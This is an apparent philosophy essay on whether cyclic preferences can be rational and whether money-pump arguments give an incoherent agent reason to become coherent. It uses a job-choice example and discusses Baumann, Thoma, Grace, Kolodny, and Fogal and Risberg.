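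### Whether a cycle can be rational

The argument for having no reasons treats the client's cycle as a breakdown. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, holds that some cycles are not even mistakes. Fred is hungry and plans to buy a slice of pizza for $2. He realises that he could have spaghetti, which he likes more, for $4, and then that he could have saltimbocca, a veal dish he likes more still, for $6. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him. But $4 does matter, and he is not so fond of saltimbocca that he would pay that much more for it than for the pizza. Baumann illustrates Fred's preferences by adding the advantage in taste to the advantage in price:

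| Comparison | Taste | Price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | 0.3 | −0.001 | 0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | 0.799 | 0.199 |

All the totals are positive, so Fred has a cycle. Baumann contrasts him with Kurt, who cares only about taste and prefers a banana to an apple, an apple to a peach, and a peach to a banana. Kurt is irrational, because nothing could explain his preferences. Fred's cycle results from two ordinary features of human choice. He cares about more than one thing, and how much a price difference matters to him is not proportional to its size. According to Baumann, Fred cannot do better with the options he has, so it is not true that he ought to.

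Baumann thinks options have value only in comparison with one another, which is why he calls his table of differences a useful fiction. One objection is that Fred has miscounted, since two steps of $2 make $4 and he should not treat each step as worth 0.001 and the whole as worth 0.799. Baumann replies that this assumes each meal has a value of its own. He also thinks it doesn't help to ask Fred which of the three meals he likes best, because Fred could find out only by comparing them in pairs.

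This reply is not fully convincing, because Fred knows that he is about to spend $4 more than he planned, and he cares about that amount. His reason for ignoring each $2 seems weaker when he considers both steps together. In *Can quasi-cyclical preferences be rational?*, Dohrn raises doubts about a related claim by Bermúdez concerning quasi-cycles. In a quasi-cycle, someone prefers one option to another under one description and reverses the preference under a different description, though she knows that both descriptions apply to the same thing. Dohrn questions whether people have such preferences and whether they could be rational.

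Baumann accepts only cycles whose members are all good or all bad. He calls an option neutral if it is as good for a person as something whose presence and absence are equally good to her, such as having a prime number of hairs on her head. Good options are better than neutral ones, and bad options are worse. He rejects cycles that include both good and bad options because they would imply that something bad was better than something good.

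These definitions use only comparisons, so the client can apply them without a utility function. If she prefers each of the three offers to something that makes no difference to her, each is good by her own preferences. If D is bad by the same test, her cyclic preferences do not justify staying with D. This is a preference-based answer to the claim that nothing counts in favor of any act.

Baumann accepts that there is no best option when every option in a cycle is better than everything outside it, as the client's offers are. He denies that this leads to scepticism about choice. The client has a reason to take one of the offers, but that doesn't mean she has a reason to take a particular one over all the others. The same is true of someone who has to post a letter and passes two identical postboxes. Baumann thinks the client should simply pick an offer. Rationality doesn't determine which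 one, but it requires her not to deliberate forever.

This advice does not depend on Baumann's claim that some cyclic preferences are rational. Kurt's preferences among fruit are irrational by Baumann's standard, but if Kurt is hungry, he still has a reason to eat a piece of fruit.

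## Whether an incoherent agent has reason to become coherent

The client has reasons to take one of the offers even though her preferences are circular. Her adviser may also want to tell her to make them coherent. To advise her on her own terms, he must base that advice on something she cares about, most obviously money. If a recruiter offers her C in place of A, then B in place of C, then A− in place of B, she will end up in firm A's job at lower pay.

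### Why the loss should count for more than the gains

*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists some conditions for the prospect of such a loss to lead an agent to become coherent. The agent has to notice the incoherence and be able to change its preferences, and the risk of loss has to be large enough to justify the effort. The agent also has to respond to the loss by wanting to become coherent. It might instead infer that losing money is good, since the loss is equivalent to a set of exchanges that were each good.

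The client could argue that every trade was an improvement by her own preferences, since she preferred C to A, B to C, and A− to B. Her adviser says she is worse off because she prefers A, the job she started with, to A−, the job she ended with. She can answer that he is relying on one of her preferences and ignoring the other three. Someone with a utility function never faces this problem, because no series of improvements can leave her with less utility than she started with.

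### An apple worth both $1 and $2

Grace gives the example of an agent who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, however many apples and dollars he has. He is willing to sell four apples for $1 each, then spend the $4 on two apples at $2 each. He is indifferent at every step, so it seems he must be indifferent between four apples and two.

Trades like these can change his holdings of apples and dollars by any amounts. To end up with x more apples and y more dollars, he buys 2x + y apples at $1 each and −(x + y) apples at $2 each, where buying a negative number means selling. For example, he can gain a dollar by buying one apple at $1 and selling it at $2, or lose a dollar by doing the reverse. The problem also affects how he values other goods. If a loaf of bread is worth $2 to him, it is worth two apples at $1 each but only one apple at $2.

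Similarly, in logic, every conclusion follows from a contradiction. Someone who believes that it is raining can infer that either it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. If he also believes that it is not raining, he can rule out the first possibility and conclude that the moon is made of cheese.

If everything is equally valuable to the apple trader, the preferences he might adopt seem equally valuable too. He can say it would be better to settle on one price for apples, but he can equally say it would be better to add a third price. Becoming less coherent then looks as good as becoming more coherent.

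This argument assumes that indifference is transitive. If the trader's indifference is transitive, he is indifferent between all combinations of apples and money. Those preferences are coherent, since a utility function that gives every combination the same number fits them. He therefore has nothing to reform, and he does not mind losing a dollar.

Now suppose that he prefers four apples to two, as most people would. His preferences then form a cycle, because he is indifferent between four apples and $4, and between $4 and two apples. His indifference is not transitive, so we cannot infer from this chain that he values four apples and two equally. Similarly, the coffee drinker is indifferent between each cup and the next, but it doesn't follow that she does not care how much sugar is in her coffee. So an agent with these two prices can be incoherent about apples and money, or indifferent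 between all amounts of them, but not both.

The comparison with logic has a similar weakness. People don't always believe everything that follows from their beliefs, and a person with contradictory beliefs about the weather usually has no odd beliefs about the moon. Some logicians also reject the rules that let any conclusion follow from a contradiction. Grace herself points out that slightly incoherent people don't seem to think they are indifferent between everything, and she suspects that incoherence may sometimes stay within a limited area.

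The client's incoherence is limited. Even if we applied transitivity to all her preferences, we could show only that each offer was better than itself and that A− was both better and worse than A. We could not show that D was better than any of them, because she does not prefer D to anything. Her rule of counting attributes would have her choose firm A's job over D even if firm A's job were unpaid, since it would still beat D on interest and location. If she would refuse to work for nothing, she has a reason, independent of the cycle, to change her rule.

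### Gains that cancel out

The spread of indifference is therefore no obstacle to reform, but the adviser still has to explain why the client's preference for A over A− should count for more than the three preferences that led her to A−. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that preferences between whole options cannot explain this. In the client's case, B and A− each beat one of the other offers and lose to two, so on Thoma's view no rule based only on such preferences could permit one and forbid the other.

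The covering rule is a counterexample because it forbids A−, which A covers, but permits B. Thoma is still right about the larger question, since the rule did not protect the client from the recruiter and does not explain why a loss of pay matters more than her other frustrated preferences.

Thoma's own explanation again starts from desires about features of the options, which for the client are pay, interest and location. Each trade affects these differently:

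| Trade | Pay | Interest | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for C | Worse | Better | Better |
| C for B | Better | Better | Worse |
| B for A− | Better | Worse | Better |
| All three | Slightly worse | The same | The same |

The adviser can now say that he has counted the gains too. Every gain in interest or location had disappeared by the end, leaving only the pay cut, which satisfies none of the client's desires.

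This reply assumes that the client cared only about where she ended up. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped a customer who paid to fly to Paris and then paid to fly home. The customer wanted to spend some time in Paris, so she got what she paid for. If the client had enjoyed a month in each job, the table would need another column. But she only exchanged contracts, and got nothing from holding C or B for a few minutes.

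The reply also fails for an agent that has only brute comparisons between whole options and no separate desire for money. Such an agent has no reason to treat the loss differently from any other frustrated preference, so Grace's challenge still applies. Most people are not like this. Even Kurt, who has circular preferences among fruits for no reason, presumably wants to keep his money.

### Reform that reduces waste

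A desire for money also helps determine how an incoherent agent reforms. Grace argues that such an agent usually becomes a similar one with less internal conflict. If it was indifferent about trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball, it is more likely to settle on a price of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire, such as to ride a dolphin. She adds that a more coherent agent generally wastes less, because it no longer works against itself.

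If the apple trader wants to keep his money, he has a reason to replace his two prices with a single price of $1.50, because he could no longer lose money by buying an apple and selling it again. The similarity between his old and new preferences is not enough to favor this change. Adding a third price of $3 would also change his preferences only a little, but he could then lose $2 each time he bought an apple and resold it.

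Grace makes this argument about advanced AI. In one of her examples, an AI assistant offers to buy its user a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for access to morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot attend the morning classes. If the assistant prefers the user to have more money, it has a reason to change how it makes these choices. Grace concludes that agents with preferences are under some pressure to become coherent, though she does not know how strong it is. She observes that it has not been strong enough to stop people making the common choices in Allais's problem.

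Her argument is mainly a prediction about how agents will change. It assumes that incoherent agents have reason to reform, though she says in a note that she is unsure whether they should want to by their own standards. Agents can also avoid waste without becoming completely coherent. The trader could keep both prices and refuse to sell an apple for less than he had paid.

### Wanting to be settled

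The client could similarly keep her cyclic preferences and stop trading in time. Thoma argues that whether this is a good response depends partly on what preferences are.

Suppose the client's preference between two jobs sums up everything she wants from them. Her desires for pay, interest and location may not settle how to weigh one against another, so several rankings could represent them equally well. If B, C, A is one of these rankings, she does nothing wrong by her own desires when she keeps B and refuses A−, even though she prefers A−. She avoids the pay cut without giving up her cyclic preferences. If only one ranking represented her desires correctly, and it had no cycle, her present preferences would be a mistake even if no one could exploit them.

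If a preference is a disposition to choose, then the client no longer prefers A− to B when she refuses to exchange B for A−. But she needs this new disposition only for that one decision, and her old preferences can return afterwards.

Even without a cycle, she could still end up with a pay cut. Suppose that in the morning she ranks the jobs B, C, A, A− from best to worst, so she trades A for C and then C for B. In the afternoon, she ranks them A, A−, B, C and trades B for A−. Her preferences were coherent in both the morning and the afternoon, but she ends the day in her original job at lower pay.

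But if her dispositions never change, she can be sure of avoiding such losses only by having no cycle. Thoma concludes that the money-pump argument succeeds for people who want their dispositions to choose to be stable, both over time and when other options become available. She considers this desire neither strange nor rare. It amounts to wanting to have settled how to weigh things like pay and location against each other. But a theory about how best to satisfy one's desires cannot require anyone to have this desire.

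Thoma finds it somewhat ironic that many decision theorists reject resolute choice when, she concludes, their own requirements depend on a desire for steadiness that goes well beyond sticking to a single plan.

Some philosophers doubt that losing something over a series of choices has to be irrational. Thoma discusses an example of Broome's in which God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son, and Abraham cannot compare obedience to God with his son's life. He starts up the mountain, then reconsiders and turns back. Each choice may have been permissible when he made it, but he has lost his son's trust, which he would have kept by staying at home. This doubt is easier to answer in the case of someone who wants to be steady, because switching frustrates one of her desires.

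Stability also has a drawback. If the self-torturer always prefers setting 300 to setting 301, he will refuse the extra $10,000 even on a day when he can take only that one step. But people with stable preferences don't have to watch for a harmful series of offers, which is useful because people rarely know what offers are coming and sometimes forget what they turned down.

The adviser can therefore ask the client whether she wants to be settled in this way. If she does, he can recommend that she reform her preferences on the basis of what she wants. If not, the danger of meeting a recruiter like this one gives her only a weak reason to reform them, because few recruiters offer jobs in a circle.

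### Coherence for its own sake

The philosopher Niko Kolodny doubts that an incoherent agent would still have a reason to be coherent if nobody could exploit her and she had no wish to be settled. He finds it hard to believe that a tidy mind matters in itself, as pleasure, friendship and knowledge do.

Kolodny then has to explain why incoherence looks like a fault. In *Coherence and Incoherence* (*Philosophical Review*, 2025), Fogal and Risberg discuss an explanation that Kolodny and others have developed. On this view, if someone's attitudes are incoherent, at least one of them must be a wrong response to her reasons. For example, nobody can have good enough evidence both that it is raining and that it is not. A person who believes both has a reason to give up whichever belief her evidence does not support, and she doesn't need a further reason to be coherent.

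This explanation fits the client if preferring one job to another is correct only when that job is better, and if "better than" cannot be circular. Then at least one of her preferences is wrong, and the facts about the jobs give her a reason to drop it. But if those facts do not determine how to compare pay with location, her reasons may permit each preference taken separately.

Fogal and Risberg mention a similar problem about intentions. Selim has equally strong reasons to intend to drink coffee and to intend not to. Either intention would be reasonable, but he would be incoherent if he had both. If his case is possible, a person can be incoherent even though no single attitude conflicts with their reasons.

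Kolodny has also tried to explain why "be rational" can sound like good advice. If someone believes she ought to see a doctor but doesn't intend to go, the advice draws her attention to reasons she already thinks she has. The advice is less useful to the client, because she thinks she has good reasons for all three preferences, and attending to those reasons would not lead her to give up any of them.

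Even if an incoherent agent wanted to reform, she might not be able to reason her way to coherent preferences. Broome raised this problem in an essay on whether people can reason with preferences at all. Someone who believes that it is raining and that rain makes the streets wet can conclude from these beliefs that the streets are wet, without having to think about her own mind.

The client could reason about her preferences, noting that she prefers A to B and B to C, and concluding that she ought to prefer A to C. But this conclusion is a belief, and she could accept it and still prefer C to A. To reason *with* her preferences, she would have to move directly from two of them to a new one. This is easiest to imagine if preferring A to B means judging that A is better, since she could then reason that A is better than B and B is better than C, so A is better than C. It is harder to see how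 she could do this if a preference is only a disposition to choose, because a disposition need not involve any thought she could reason from.

Even if preferences are judgements, a further difficulty remains. The client could start from her preferences for B over C and C over A and conclude just as validly that B is better than A. She can reason her way out of the cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences.

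### What it is for preferences to clash

Worsnip (2018), in *What is (In)coherence?*, argues that attitudes are incoherent, roughly, if part of what it is to have them is to be disposed to give up at least one when one sees clearly that one has them all. If this is right, an incoherent agent already has some tendency to become coherent.

The client is a difficult case for this account because she has considered her three preferences together and given up none of them. Worsnip could say that something is blocking her disposition to revise them, such as her attachment to counting attributes. Or her attitudes might not be preferences. Grace suggests that an incoherent agent may have only decision criteria, such as "given X and Y, choose X", which need not imply anything about other pairs. The client would then have one instruction for each pair of offers, and these would conflict only when she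 had to choose from all three.

Many other recent accounts hold that attitudes are incoherent when they are bound to fail in some way, for example because they cannot all be satisfied. Fogal and Risberg object that such accounts overlook the difference between attitudes that support one another and attitudes that are unrelated. If someone prefers strawberries to apples, apples to cherries, and strawberries to cherries, their preferences support one another. If they instead prefer strawberries to apples, *Star Wars* to *Star Trek*, and talking with people to talking with parrots, their preferences don't conflict, but they are unrelated.

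On Fogal and Risberg's own account, attitudes exert pressure on one another. For example, preferring strawberries to apples and apples to cherries supports preferring strawberries to cherries, and opposes the reverse. To find out what a set of attitudes supports, we can imagine that the person has decisive reasons for those attitudes and ask what else those reasons would support. If the client had decisive reasons to prefer A to B and B to C, she would have a strong reason to prefer A to C. Her preference for C over A therefore conflicts with the other two, whether or not she has good reasons for them.

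They leave open whether she therefore has a reason to change, and they doubt that everything significant about rationality has to be a matter of reasons. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* defends the different view that coherence may not matter on its own but can matter in combination with other standards, such as responding to evidence. An adviser who took this view would encourage the client to look again at the jobs and at what she wants from them, rather than to remove the cycle as quickly as possible.

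### Which preference to give up

Fogal and Risberg's account also helps explain why a demand for coherence gives the client so little guidance. They consider someone who intends to go for a run, believes she must get out of bed to do so, and intends to stay in bed. She could reasonably give up either intention because of her other two attitudes. Giving up the belief that running requires getting out of bed would also make her coherent, but she could not reasonably do that just because she intends to run and to stay in bed.

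The client's preferences have no such asymmetry. Any two of them conflict with the third, so she could break the cycle by dropping any one of them and leaving a gap, without adopting the opposite preference. If she drops her preference for C over A, the other two leave A as the only offer to which she prefers nothing else. If she drops A over B, that offer is B, and if she drops B over C, it is C. Which preference she drops therefore determines which job she should take.

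A much weaker preference might be the natural one to drop, but the client stands by all three, and counting her choices leaves three rankings tied. She could try scoring the jobs on each attribute. Thoma notes that there is a large literature on combining several criteria into one decision, with no agreement on which method is best. Suppose the client gives these scores, which match her original rankings by pay, interest and location:

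| | Pay | Interest | Location | Sum | Product | Points below target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5 | 17 | 100 | 5 |
| B | 6 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 96 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 15 | 120 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 11 |

Adding the scores gives the ranking A, B, C, which contradicts only her preference for C over A. Multiplying them penalises a job more heavily for a very low score and gives C, A, B, which contradicts only her preference for B over C. The last column ranks the jobs by their total shortfall from targets of 5 for pay, 7 for interest and 2 for location. This gives B, C, A, which contradicts only her preference for A over B.

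All three methods rank D last. To choose a method, the client would have to decide how far a high score on one attribute can make up for a low score on another, and whether it matters that a job is good enough in every respect.
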